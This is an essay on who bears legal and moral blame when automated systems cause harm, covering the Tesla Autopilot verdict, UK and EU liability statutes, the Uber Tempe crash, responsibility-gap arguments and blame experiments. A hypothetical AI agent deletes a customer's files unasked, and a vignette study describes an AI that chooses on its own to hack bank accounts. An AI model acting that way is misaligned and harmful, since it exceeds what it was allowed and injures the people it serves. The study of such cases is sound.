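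A jury can assign most of the blame to a driver and still have grounds to punish the carmaker, because a company can behave recklessly and still contribute less to a particular crash than an even more reckless driver did. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues instead that a jury that mainly blamed the driver had no basis for punishing Tesla. Tesla also disputes that it was reckless. It says that it met or exceeded industry standards and warned drivers repeatedly, and that a Florida appeals court threw out punitive damages on nearly identical evidence in *Tesla v. Banner* in 2025.

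The percentages of fault still matter in the dispute over Florida's cap, which limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Tesla argues that the base should be the $42.57 million it owes, for a maximum of $127.71 million. If the base is the full $129 million, the cap is $387 million and the punitive award fits under it. Tesla's base would therefore reduce the award by about $72 million. Tesla supports its reading with the example of a defendant who is 1% responsible for a loss of $300,000. That defendant would owe $3,000 in compensation, but could face punitive damages of $900,000 if the base were the full loss. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits the punitive award to the amount it owes in compensatory damages, $42.57 million.

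Nobody knows exactly why the jury awarded punitive damages. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor who testified for the plaintiffs, told a Bloomberg podcast that jurors were responding to Tesla's concealment of crash data. But according to Tesla, which attached a transcript of the podcast to its motion, Judge Bloom had ruled that the handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Bloom sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, after an independent researcher recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

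Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to reverse the judgment or at least apply the cap to the lower base. The appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), so Tesla's 33% share of fault and the $200 million in punitive damages could both still change.

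### What the 33% measures

The figure is the considered judgement of eight people, not a measurement of how much of the crash Tesla caused. But they heard both sides' experts, followed the rules of evidence and applied Florida's definition of fault, so it is better evidence about responsibility than a press statement from either side.

One reason is that the percentages must total 100%. A verdict form from an earlier Autopilot case, which Trellis' *Special Verdict Form* reproduces, set this requirement for Tesla, the California transport agency and the other parties, though Tesla settled on the eve of trial. The rule makes sense for dividing damages, since the plaintiffs should not collect more than they lost. But causes don't divide this way, because Dana's crash needed both her failure and the software's, and nothing in those facts makes one of them 60% of the cause.

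The verdict also combines several disputes in one number. The jury found that Tesla's technology enabled McGee to take his eyes off the road and then failed to warn him that the road was ending, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash*. The 33% doesn't show how much weight the jurors gave to the missing geofence, the driver monitoring, the braking or the warnings. Tesla argues that if the evidence for even one theory was insufficient, the court must order a new trial, because nobody can tell which theory the jury relied on. For the same reason, an engineer can't use the verdict to identify which feature to fix.

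Bloom let the verdict stand without confirming that 33% was the right share for Tesla. Tesla had argued that McGee's share should have been 100% or close to it. A judge reviewing a verdict asks whether a reasonable jury could have reached it, or whether it goes clearly against the weight of the evidence, so a verdict assigning Tesla 20% or 45% might well have survived the same review.

### Statutes that settle part of the question in advance

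The Benavides verdict came more than six years after the crash. Legislatures can shorten such disputes by deciding beforehand who is liable for what an automated system does.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides liability most directly. It covers cars that can drive themselves safely and legally without anyone monitoring the road, which excludes Dana's car and McGee's. While such a car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge" and is immune from prosecution for how it drives, including speeding or dangerous driving. That person remains responsible for other matters, such as insurance and making sure children wear seat belts. A company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must register as the car's "authorised self-driving entity" and keep the car up to the legal safety standard. Regulators can fine the company or withdraw the car's authorisation.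 The company also commits a crime if it withholds or falsifies important safety information.

Under the Act, a car that needs the human to drive must issue a "transition demand" and give the person time to respond. The immunity lasts until that time runs out, so the user would not become the legally responsible driver if the system gave up control 0.8 seconds before an impact. Someone who ignores a proper demand loses the immunity once the period ends.

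Under the UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an automated car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and can then seek to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. The victim does not have to prove a software defect, but the insurer can reduce the payment if the victim was partly to blame. Most of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is not yet in force. In June 2025, the government said it aimed to implement that Act fully in the second half of 2027.

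The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It makes a manufacturer liable for a defect without proof of negligence, and it takes into account how the product changes if it keeps learning after sale. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A 1985 directive still governs older products.

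The directive's most important provision for jointly caused harms is that a manufacturer whose defective product helped cause an injury cannot reduce what it owes the victim because a third party also contributed. It has to pay in full and then pursue the third party under national law. If a court applied that rule to the Key Largo crash and agreed that the car was defective, Tesla would owe all the compensatory damages instead of 33%, although the directive provides for no punitive damages. The injured person's own fault can still reduce the award, so a driver in McGee's position could lose some or all of his compensation.

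The directive also lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is at least likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption.

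California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, is much narrower. It stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit on the ground that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or point to the fault of other people. The law would therefore have made little difference to Tesla, which argued that the human had been in control. It matters more when, for example, an AI agent deletes a customer's files and the company that deployed it says nobody told the agent to do so. Under AB 316, that is not a defence in itself, and the company cannot assign part of the fault to the software, which cannot pay damages.

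### Liability claims against driverless fleets

Hanson Bridgett notes that a jury can no longer assign two-thirds of the fault to the driver when a car or lorry has no human supervisor. Responsibility still has to be divided between the company and other road users, and insurance claims offer a rough measure of that division over many crashes.

The largest published comparison using such claims concerns Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In 2024, Luigi Di Lillo of the reinsurer Swiss Re and colleagues, some of them at Waymo, counted third-party liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. In these claims, someone else seeks payment from the vehicle's side for damage or injury. They found nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury. From Swiss Re's data on privately owned cars in the same areas, they estimated that human drivers would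 have generated 78 property damage claims and 26 injury claims over the same distance, which makes the reductions 88% and 92%. Both injury claims were still open, and the numbers are so small that one more injury claim would have noticeably changed the 92% figure.

Liability claims are closer to a measure of fault than a count of all crashes is. If other drivers run into the back of a stationary taxi ten times, and the taxi hits a parked car once, the taxi has been in 11 crashes but has probably led to only one successful liability claim against its operator. Claims also avoid the problem that companies report crashes more thoroughly than ordinary drivers do. But claims are not court findings. People don't claim for every scratch, injury claims can take years to resolve, and a company may pay a doubtful claim to avoid a public dispute.

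Claims can also leave out the AI system's part in causing harm. Suppose a driverless taxi brakes hard for a plastic bag and the car behind hits it. Insurers usually blame the driver behind for not keeping a safe distance, so the taxi company may never receive a claim, even though better software would have prevented the crash.

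## The moral crumple zone argument and its critics

Google published the accident record of its self-driving test cars between 2015 and 2017 and attributed almost every accident to a human driver. A surprising number were rear-end collisions, and the cars' own driving may have helped cause them, as with the taxi that brakes for a plastic bag. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses this example in an argument about automated systems in general.

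A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish, an anthropologist, argues that the nearest human operator can similarly protect a complex automated system by absorbing the moral and legal responsibility when it fails. She thinks this can happen by accident or by design.

The argument contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is the descriptive claim that operators get more blame than their control over the system justifies. The second is the causal claim that blaming operators protects the technology and its makers. Either could be true without the other. For example, a court could punish a driver too harshly and still make the carmaker pay all the damages.

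### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

Elish's main evidence is two accidents and the news coverage of them. On 28 March 1979, maintenance workers clearing a clogged pipe at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, so they inferred it from an auxiliary tank. Because the tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

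Two weeks later, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident "primarily on human error". The presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures, but it also found systemic problems at the plant. Managers had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble and had kept the reactor running.

In 2009, an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, which disconnected the autopilot and disabled the software protection that normally prevents a stall. One of the pilots wrongly pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. The cockpit's design made recovery harder. The two control sticks moved independently, so neither pilot knew that one was pushing forward while the other pulled back. At the steepest angles, the computer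 treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, which started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes.

Elish thinks the coverage reflects a mismatch between who controls a system and who is held responsible for it. A US regulation that makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft has stayed the same for decades, while software has taken over most of the flying. The rules for certifying autopilots have a similar effect. Under them, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, no certified part has malfunctioned, so only the pilot is left to blame.

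Early coverage of both accidents focused mostly on the operators. Whether they got too much blame depends on how much they deserved, and Elish accepts that they made serious errors. Her case is stronger for Three Mile Island, where the operators had the wrong information, than for the Air France flight, where she thinks the pilots at first had enough knowledge and time to recover.

There is much less evidence that the blame protected anyone. By Elish's own account, Three Mile Island profoundly shaped the American nuclear industry, and one of the commission's central recommendations was to design controls around the people who use them. She doesn't try to show that the makers would have suffered more if the press had blamed the operators less, as the causal claim requires.

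Elish offers a counterexample. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses, and the *New York Times* blamed the computer instead of the technicians. She says this was because the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault, and because the technicians had no way of seeing that the machine had malfunctioned. She therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly right after a highly publicised accident in which an operator was visibly in a position to act.

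### The Tempe crash, second by second

The crash that opens Elish's paper fits that description, and its legal consequences were still unfolding when she wrote. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Uber intended the car, a modified Volvo, to drive a fixed route by itself, but the software was unfinished and Vasquez's job was to watch the road and take over when necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds:

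| Seconds before impact | The software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as "other", meaning an unknown object, and assumes she is stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
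| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that she will travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Returns to "other" and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Returns to "bicycle", now in the car's path; treats this as an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down until about 1 second before impact, then looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
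| 0.02 | Disengages when Vasquez turns the wheel, at 39 mph | Starts to steer left |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software could not predict her path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for jaywalking. She was walking steadily across the road, but each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions and treated her as a new object with no history of movement.

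The braking rules made things worse. Uber's engineers worried about false alarms, so in an emergency the software waited one second before braking, to check that the hazard was real and give the operator time to act. It gave no alert when the wait began. After that second, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely, and not just to make the impact less severe. The design relied on Vasquez to act in the last 1.2 seconds, but the software didn't warn her until 0.2 seconds were left.

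The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. In simulations that Volvo ran for the NTSB, assuming perfect sensors, its system avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber solved both compatibility problems and left Volvo's braking on. It also rewrote its own software to store an object's past positions and account for jaywalkers. In Uber's simulation, the new version braked more than four seconds before the point of impact.

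### What Vasquez did and what Uber had decided

Vasquez's personal phone streamed the television talent show *The Voice* throughout the trip. According to the NTSB, she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put it. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. On the same stretch of road in the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers later gave another account, in which the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she read work messages on a company phone on her knee.

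The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and prevent the crash. Uber banned phone use in moving cars, and Vasquez knew the rule.

Uber had also made the operator's job harder. Until the autumn of 2017, it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both tasks to one person with a tablet. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) reports that staff who trained the operators were uneasy about the change. It also reports that five days before the crash, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division emailed executives and lawyers, urging them to put a second operator back in each car. Uber told the magazine that it had not made the change to save money.

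Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers. Uber had no dedicated safety manager. It knew that operators used their phones, because between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them doing so and fired nine.

### Who answered for Herzberg's death

Vasquez failed to monitor the road and the automation because her phone distracted her throughout the trip, and the NTSB named this failure as the probable cause. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. They also included Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. Neither the probable cause nor the contributing factors directly mention the software's failure to recognise Herzberg. The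 Board reasoned that unfinished software will inevitably fail, so safety depends on the safeguards around it. As in the BlueCruise cases, the Board addressed no recommendations to drivers.

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it sent the case to another Arizona county to avoid a conflict of interest. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Her one-page letter gives no reasons for this finding, but she writes that the widely shared video of the crash probably misrepresented what happened, and she recommends an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have seen. In Stanford CIS's *Uber Not Criminally Liable In Death Of Woman Hit By Self-Driving Car*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith cautions that the letter does not exonerate Uber.

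Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. The charge carried at least a year in prison, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. "The defendant had one job and one job only," the prosecutor told the court. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because a crash was bound to happen with only one person in the car.

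Much of this supports Elish's descriptive claim. Vasquez was the only person prosecutors charged. Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault but that the backup driver might face charges. Wired reports that Uber's representatives told investigators that avoiding Herzberg had been Vasquez's job. It also reports that a technical manager, worried that Vasquez would take too much of the blame, phoned the lead detective to warn him.

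But Vasquez had more control than the operators in Elish's older cases. The Air France pilots faced alarms that sounded when they responded correctly, and the Three Mile Island operators had a misleading gauge. Vasquez had a clear view of a lit road and needed only to look at it. The press turned its attention to her largely after the streaming records came out, and those records were relevant evidence.

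The causal claim is weaker, because nobody treated the technology as faultless. Investigators published its main failures two months after the crash. Arizona suspended Uber's testing, and Uber laid off nearly 300 people in Tempe and postponed its driverless taxi from 2018 to 2022. A month after the prosecutor cleared the company, investors put $1 billion into its self-driving division, so Uber did recover, at least for a time, but nothing shows that it recovered because Vasquez took the blame. Companies have an obvious interest in blaming the user, as Amazon did after an outage involving its coding agent Kiro, but Uber also protected itself in a more conventional way, by settling with Herzberg's husband and daughter ten days after the crash. Fortune (2018) observed that the settlement spared Uber a possible court precedent on liability.

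### Is it fair to blame an operator who breaks the rules?

Vasquez accepted a paid job whose main duty was to watch the road, trained for three weeks, and broke a rule she knew. On this view, she is no more a crumple zone than a lifeguard who watches television while a swimmer drowns. Some of her colleagues agreed. Flavio Beltran, whom Uber had fired for taking a photo with his phone while on duty, told Wired that what she did was far worse than his lapse.

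The usual reply is that Uber gave its safety driver a job that people cannot do well for long. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move around a dial and report its occasional double jumps, and found that they missed noticeably more of them after the first half-hour. Automation adds another problem, because people who supervise a machine that rarely fails come to expect it to work. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers did two tasks by hand on a flight simulator while automation monitored the engine gauges. They caught about four-fifths of the automation's failures when its reliability varied, but about a third when its reliability was constant.

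Uber's own cars provided similar evidence. On his first day alone in a car, an operator in Pittsburgh took a photo at a red light and reported himself. The recording showed that he had kept typing after the car moved off, which he did not remember. Vasquez had completed her route 73 times. In *Death By Uber 4*, the human-factors specialist Marc Green argues that the NTSB contradicted itself by correctly describing an inevitable loss of vigilance and then "inexplicably" naming the person who suffered it as the probable cause.

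This reply succeeds only in part. Research on vigilance explains why someone who is trying to watch the road drifts off, and it explains less well why someone starts a television show before setting out. The 1993 experiment also had a version in which monitoring the gauges was the volunteers' only task, and there they caught nearly all the failures. That counts against Uber for adding a tablet to the job, and against Vasquez for adding a phone. (A short laboratory session is of course much easier than months of driving the same loop.)

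So it seems fair to blame Vasquez, though less than if she had been driving an ordinary car. The research does more to increase Uber's blame than to reduce hers. If operators predictably stop watching, a company that removes the second operator and leaves the recordings unchecked can foresee the result. Blaming Uber more does not require blaming her less. The unfairness in Tempe was mostly that she alone faced prosecution. Punishing her would have done little to prevent a crash with another solo operator on a 73rd lap. When Uber resumed testing, it used two operators per car and a camera that alerted both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds.

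### The opposite worry

Other philosophers fear that nobody will deserve the blame. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that the makers and operators of a machine that learns cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do, so it is unfair to hold them morally responsible or liable. In his view, society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

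Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in a 2007 paper, *Killer Robots*. Suppose an autonomous weapon bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned that it would sometimes choose the wrong target, the commander did not choose this one, and nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong, because a just war requires that someone be responsible for each death.

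The same machine can raise both worries, because a responsibility gap concerns who deserves blame and a moral crumple zone concerns who receives it. Suppose Dana had been watching the road, but her car swerved into the van too suddenly for her to react, because of a quirk in its training that no engineer could have foreseen. If neither she nor the engineers deserve blame, there is a responsibility gap. If prosecutors charge her anyway because she was in the driver's seat, she becomes a moral crumple zone. People want someone to answer for a death, and that pressure can lead them to blame someone even when no one deserves it.

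Tempe was not a clear example of a responsibility gap, because the software's failures came from its makers' choices rather than from anything unexpected it had learned. People at Uber chose to discard an object's history, delay braking and make no allowance for jaywalkers, even though they trained operators to watch for jaywalkers. Responsibility was hard to assign because many people had each made a small part of those choices. Any gap would be in blame rather than legal liability, where Matthias's claim now looks too strong because the UK's insurance rule and the EU's directive make someone pay without proof that anyone was negligent.

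### Closing the gap, denying it or living with it

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a way to prevent gaps in 2018. They argue that people should keep "meaningful human control" over autonomous systems, and that having a human in the loop is not enough. Their account has two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
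- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and also understands their own moral responsibility for its effects.

Uber's car failed the tracking condition, since anyone would regard a person in the road as a reason to brake, even away from a crosswalk. Whether it met the tracing condition is harder to judge. Vasquez had learned about the system's limits, but if a role demands more attention than people can sustain, assigning someone to it creates only the appearance of control. The proposal is most useful to designers, who can apply it before anyone gets hurt, and less useful to a court after control has failed.

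Daniel Tigard (2021) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap at all. He argues that holding someone responsible covers several practices, such as judging their character, demanding an explanation and imposing sanctions, and that some of these remain possible when others do not. Perhaps nobody at Uber deserves prison, for example, but Herzberg's family can still demand that its engineers explain themselves and change the car. Peter Königs (2022) argues more cautiously that believers in responsibility gaps have not made clear when such gaps occur or why they would be so bad. These arguments work well against the claim that nothing can be done after an accident. They are less convincing to someone who thinks a death calls for blame in particular, which explanations and repairs do not provide.

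John Danaher thinks we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. In a 2022 paper he considers tragic choices, in which every option sacrifices something of moral importance, such as deciding which of two patients gets the only ventilator. Whoever decides carries guilt even after choosing well, and handing the decision to a machine can relieve people of that guilt. His argument covers a narrow set of cases and doesn't excuse Uber, because braking for Herzberg would have sacrificed nothing comparable.

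### What hand-picked cases can establish

Elish chose Three Mile Island and Air France 447 because she thought they illustrated the moral crumple zone. Cases chosen this way can show that a pattern exists and how it arises, for instance through a certification rule that counts a botched handover as pilot error, but they cannot show how common it is. Measuring that would require collecting accidents without knowing who was blamed, then comparing the blame with how much control each party had. Such a sample would also include cases in which a manufacturer was held liable, such as the $243 million judgment against Tesla.

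Tempe is slightly better evidence, because Elish wrote about it before the outcome. She predicted that self-driving cars would probably create moral crumple zones, and prosecutors then charged the operator, Vasquez, but not the company. But newspapers were already reporting in June 2018 that Vasquez might face charges, so this was not a difficult prediction. It also concerned who would be blamed, not whether that person would deserve it. In a real crash, the operator's control, the rules she broke and the severity of the harm occur together, so separating their effects on blame takes an experiment that varies one at a time.

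## Experiments on whom people blame

Psychologists usually study blame with vignettes, which are short fictional stories. Each participant reads a randomly chosen version and rates the characters in it. If two versions differ only in whether a human or a machine made the mistake, a difference in the average ratings shows how that detail affects blame. In the best-known driving experiments, people blame the human more than the machine when both fail. Other experiments have found the opposite, and much of the conflict comes from differences in what each party does in the stories.

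### Two drivers who both fail

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) describes cars with two drivers. The primary driver drives, and the secondary driver watches and steps in to correct mistakes. Either can be a human or a machine. In Dana's car, the machine is the primary driver and Dana is the secondary driver. In a car with Toyota's Guardian system, the human is the primary driver and the system can take over in an emergency.

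Participants read about two crashes, each of which killed a pedestrian:

- In a missed intervention, the primary driver stays on a course that will hit the pedestrian, and the secondary driver fails to swerve. Both make a mistake.
- In a bad intervention, the primary driver is on a safe course, but the secondary driver steers into the pedestrian. Only the secondary driver makes a mistake.

They then rated how blameworthy each driver was and how far each one caused the death, on separate scales from 0 to 100. The two questions got such similar answers that the researchers combined them. These are the averages from the first study, which had 786 participants from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks:

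| Primary and secondary driver | Missed intervention: primary | Missed intervention: secondary | Bad intervention: primary | Bad intervention: secondary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 73.5 | 74.0 | 21.4 | 84.2 |
| Human and machine | 77.7 | 53.5 | 19.3 | 83.9 |
| Machine and human | 57.2 | 72.7 | 16.2 | 86.9 |
| Machine and machine | 67.5 | 68.5 | 22.1 | 81.1 |

When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver about equally whether it was a human or a machine. When a human and a machine shared the car and both made mistakes, the human's blame rating was about 17 points higher. Humans received roughly the same ratings whether they shared the car with a machine or another human. The machine's rating was about 68 when it shared the car with another machine, but between 53 and 57 when it shared the car with a human. Participants rated humans and machines as equally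 competent, so the gap does not seem to come from low expectations of the machine.

The published version, Awad and Levine (2020), reports five studies, in which the gap in blame varies widely. It was about 17 points in the first two studies and 10.7 in a study where 375 participants read stories that looked like newspaper articles. When the polling company YouGov ran that same study on 2,000 people who mirrored the US population, the gap fell to 2.6 points. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the drop, because the 95% confidence intervals (roughly 6 to 15 points and 1 to 4 points) do not overlap. The YouGov participants were older, with a median age of 49 compared with the low thirties in the earlier Mechanical Turk samples, but nobody has shown that age made the difference. The human still got more blame in 33 of the 40 demographic subgroups.

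The remaining study used dilemmas in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. The 2018 version found no reliable gap in this study. The 2020 version left out the ratings of the car's programmer, used a simpler statistical model and found a gap of 3.6 points. Because the result depends on these choices, the study is weak evidence for or against a gap.

### Drivers who could hardly respond

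In the first study, nothing indicated that the human who failed to intervene was unable to swerve. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) varied how able the driver was to respond. In its stories, a partially automated car has driven well for a long time when it meets a situation it cannot handle. It signals the driver to take over immediately, the driver fails to do so, and the car crashes. Fifty people read each of the five versions. In one, the driver was paying full attention. In the others, the driver was distracted for a short or a long time, either by choice (looking for a podcast or reading the news) or because their mind had wandered to dinner or a holiday.

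Participants rated the responsibility of the driver, the car and the manufacturer on separate 100-point scales. The car was rated about 65 points lower than the driver, and the manufacturer about 56 points lower than the driver. A distracted driver was rated about 10 points higher than an attentive one, but whether the distraction was deliberate made no detectable difference.

Participants understood that distraction had made the driver less aware of the road and less able to take over, but their ratings of responsibility did not reflect this. When they rated a driver 10 points less able to avoid the crash, they rated that driver less than 1 point less responsible, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. They also did not shift responsibility to the car or its maker when the driver was less able.

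This is the closest experimental test of Elish's claim that operators get more blame than their control justifies, and it supports her. But participants may have reasonably blamed drivers for getting into a state where they had little ability to avoid a crash, as we blame drunk drivers. This could explain the ratings of the driver who chose to read the news. It works less well for the one whose mind wandered, and it doesn't explain why the attentive driver still got most of the responsibility. The ratings may also reflect more than blame, because Beckers and colleagues deliberately asked about responsibility in a broad sense that covered its causal, moral, legal and role meanings. Someone could therefore give the driver a high rating simply because taking over was the driver's job.

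Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, found that people blame a human more for an AI's mistake if the human could in theory have switched to manual control. In the second study by Awad and colleagues, even a passenger in a fully automated car, who had made no driving decision, received an average blame rating of 33 out of 100 after the car failed to swerve. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Not in Control, but Liable?*, offer an explanation for such ratings. They found that people hold the occupants of driverless cars responsible because they expect occupants to foresee what could happen, not because they think occupants control the driving.

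### A bank employee and an AI teammate

Driving is an unusual case because the public knows that drivers must watch the road. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) tested a less familiar setting in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*. Across four studies, 1,801 participants considered a story in which two teammates process loan applications at a bank. An internal audit finds that the team made a harmful mistake, but participants don't learn which teammate made it. One teammate is always human, and the other is either a second human or an AI system. Participants divide the responsibility by moving a slider between the two, so every point they give to one comes off the other.

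The human got more responsibility with an AI teammate in every study:

- In the first study, 302 participants imagined that they were the employee and that their team had discriminated against applicants. They gave themselves 40.8 points with a human teammate and 47.8 with an AI.
- In the second study, 602 participants judged someone else. When the team had falsified clients' financial information, the employee's share rose from 51.4 to 64.6. When it had only put the wrong file numbers on applications, the share rose from 53.8 to 65.0, so the seriousness of the harm made little difference.
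- In the third study, 296 participants imagined that their own team had approved loans that clients could not afford. Their share rose from 48.5 to 58.9.
- The fourth study went back to discrimination and had 601 participants. The share rose from 45.3 to 55.6 for those who imagined themselves in the team, and from 55.1 to 64.1 for those who judged an employee called Jo.

The increases therefore range from 7 to 13 points. (One of the paper's tables puts the largest at 14.2, but the averages in the text give 13.2, which also fits the combined result for that study.)

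In the first study by Nyilasy and colleagues, participants with an AI teammate put slightly more than half of the responsibility on the AI, though participants were less inclined to shift responsibility to an AI than to a human colleague. The researchers' conclusion that people take responsibility on themselves even when they could easily blame the AI is a little too strong for this study.

The proposed explanation is perceived autonomy, meaning how free each teammate seems to choose its own actions. In the second study, participants also used sliders to rate which teammate had more autonomy. Having an AI teammate raised the human's autonomy score by 17.6 points, and each extra point of autonomy was associated with 0.30 extra points of responsibility. Multiplying the two gives about 5.3 points, or 44% of the total effect of 12.15 points, which leaves about 6.8 points that autonomy does not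 explain.

The study did not show that perceived autonomy causes even those 5.3 points. Participants rated responsibility before autonomy, so someone who had just put most of the responsibility on the human may have adjusted the autonomy rating to match. Testing for causation would require telling some participants that the AI could make its own decisions and others that it followed strict rules, then comparing how much responsibility they gave it. The researchers also did not preregister the studies, meaning they did not publicly commit to an analysis before seeing the data.

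There is evidence against two rival explanations. Participants rated the AI lower than a human colleague on mental abilities such as telling right from wrong, but these ratings did not predict how they divided responsibility. Having an AI teammate did not significantly increase people's sense that their self-worth was threatened, and those who did feel threatened took less responsibility.

### An AI that robs a bank

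People judge an AI much more harshly when a story says it chose to commit a crime than in the lending stories, where nobody knows what the AI did wrong. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told 50 participants about Henry Brown, who asks a widely used AI to "generate money quickly". The AI decides by itself to hack into hundreds of bank accounts. On separate scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI 80.4 and Brown 42.2 for causing the losses, and 78.4 and 45 for blame.

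Further studies changed who decided what, and then swapped the human and the AI:

| Story | Human: cause | AI: cause | Human: blame | AI: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown tells the AI to hack the bank, and it does | 82.0 | 62.2 | 86.8 | 47.5 |
| Brown asks for money, and the AI chooses hacking | 50.9 | 79.5 | 49.7 | 73.8 |
| Brown mentions needing funds, and the AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48.1 | 78.2 | 49.4 | 73.2 |
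| The AI tells Brown to hack the bank, and he does | 84.4 | 56.3 | 87.1 | 57.3 |
| The AI asks Brown to make money, and he chooses hacking | 92.7 | 27.4 | 93.9 | 25.9 |

Participants gave higher ratings to whichever of the two, the human or the AI, chose the crime. When both knowingly took part, they rated the human higher. When Brown, the human, ordered the hacking, participants thought the losses would have been about as unlikely without him as without the AI, but they still rated him as more of a cause. So their judgments of cause depended on more than whether the losses would have happened anyway.

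People also blamed a human more than an AI for the same act. In the stories, a human who responded to a request for money by choosing to hack received a blame rating of 93.9, compared with 73.8 for an AI that did so.

The fourth study added the company that developed the AI. In the version where the AI chose the hacking, the developer had skipped adequate safety tests, and Brown had gone grocery shopping while the AI worked unsupervised. Participants rated the developer about 82 for causing the losses, the AI 73.3 and Brown 38.1. Brown's rating was almost 13 points lower than in the earlier study without the developer, even though he had now also neglected to supervise the AI. The AI's rating was about 6 points lower, which Carro and Lagnado treat as largely unaffected. When Brown had ordered the hacking, adding a developer who knew of the danger didn't lower his rating, which went from 82.0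 to 85.7.

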